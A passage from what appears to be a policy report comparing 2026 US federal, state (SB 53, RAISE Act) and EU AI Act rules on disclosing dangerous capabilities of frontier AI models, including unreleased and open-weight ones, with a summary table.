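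Critics on the right made a similar complaint. On the day OpenAI began its limited preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order involuntary licensing. The complaint in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which covered an earlier White House request about Mythos, was that officials had no specific legal authority and no definite threshold. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that such limits could help Chinese competitors. Delays of two or three weeks probably do American companies little harm, but uncertainty about the next delay could do more.

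Government officials wanted to keep the hacking skill of models like Mythos away from criminals and hostile states, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure while keeping America's lead in AI. The order also states that it creates no mandatory licence. According to King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said that doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

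That denial is hard to reconcile with what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote when the controls on Fable 5 ended. He said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have used the order to make approval mandatory without support from an existing or new law.

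The argument from urgency is stronger. Congress can take years to pass a law, while the first rough match for Mythos Preview appeared within three weeks. The government also has a good reason to keep its test of hacking skill classified, since the details might show attackers what to try. But attackers would gain nothing from knowing how long a review may last or how to appeal a decision, so officials could publish those rules and still keep the test secret.

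### What state law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law requiring developers to disclose information about these risks. It applies to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

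SB 53 also requires reporting on unreleased models, though only in confidence. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Finding a dangerous capability in a test does not usually count as such an incident, because most of the definitions require that someone was harmed.

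A large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million. The fine makes companies' promises more credible but also gives them a reason to promise less. The law protects employees working on these risks if they report serious concerns to the authorities, but not if they tell the press, so an employee who thinks the public needs a warning still depends on officials to give it.

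New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The federal government opposes both laws. Baker Botts' *Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that a December 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to prepare challenges to state laws but does not itself cancel any of them.

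### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. This notice can come well before release, but it concerns computing power and might not describe what the model can do.

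Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, sets out how to comply. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks by the time they put it on the market, with a short extension in some cases. They report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish summaries where these would help assess or reduce the risk.

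A model that a company uses only internally falls largely outside the Act. The Commission therefore had to negotiate for access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on general sale. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the Commission confirmed an access agreement on 1 June, almost eight weeks after the public announcement.

| Measure | What the developer discloses | Who receives it, and when | Unreleased models? |
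|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model, voluntarily | American government, up to 30 days before trusted partners | Yes, if the developer takes part |
| June export controls | Nothing; they restricted access | Not applicable | The directive named two released models |
| GPT-5.6 request | Launch plans, capabilities and access for testing | American government, before general release | Yes, shortly before launch |
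| California's SB 53 | Risk summaries and incidents | The public at release; the state every three months, and within 15 days of an incident | Yes, in confidential summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The public at release; the state within 72 hours of an incident | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act and code | Computing power, risk reports and incidents | The Commission, from two weeks after the threshold; summaries for the public | Partly, if the model is meant for the market |

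None of these measures requires a developer to warn the public when it finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model. In the infusion pump example, a large developer makes its discovery in March. California might receive a confidential summary by June. The NSA would learn of it only if the developer chose to take part in the federal framework, and the European Commission might know only how much computing power the model had used. No law in the table would require the developer to tell the pump makers or the hospitals.

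### Developers outside these laws

The revenue and computing thresholds exclude small companies. That is reasonable for most dangers, but SB 53 would not require a small laboratory to report a dangerous biological model it had built with little computing power.

The American government has far less influence over foreign developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai than over OpenAI, which it can ask for early access with some confidence that the company will agree. The AI Act covers a Chinese model offered in Europe, and its exemption for open-source models does not apply to those with systemic risk. But a fine would come after publication, when anyone could already have a copy. The most useful restraint so far was Z.ai's voluntary delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, which no American agency could have forced.

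Even at home, the American government would find open weights hard to regulate. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left it little room to do so. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether the Constitution protects weights as speech, and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections either way.

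American courts seldom let the government block a publication in advance, and an order that does so may not last. In 1979 officials persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, and the magazine printed the article.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The directive of 12 June worked within hours because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on servers where Anthropic could block requests. Moonshot could not have switched off Kimi K3.1 Pro this way after publishing the weights in November.
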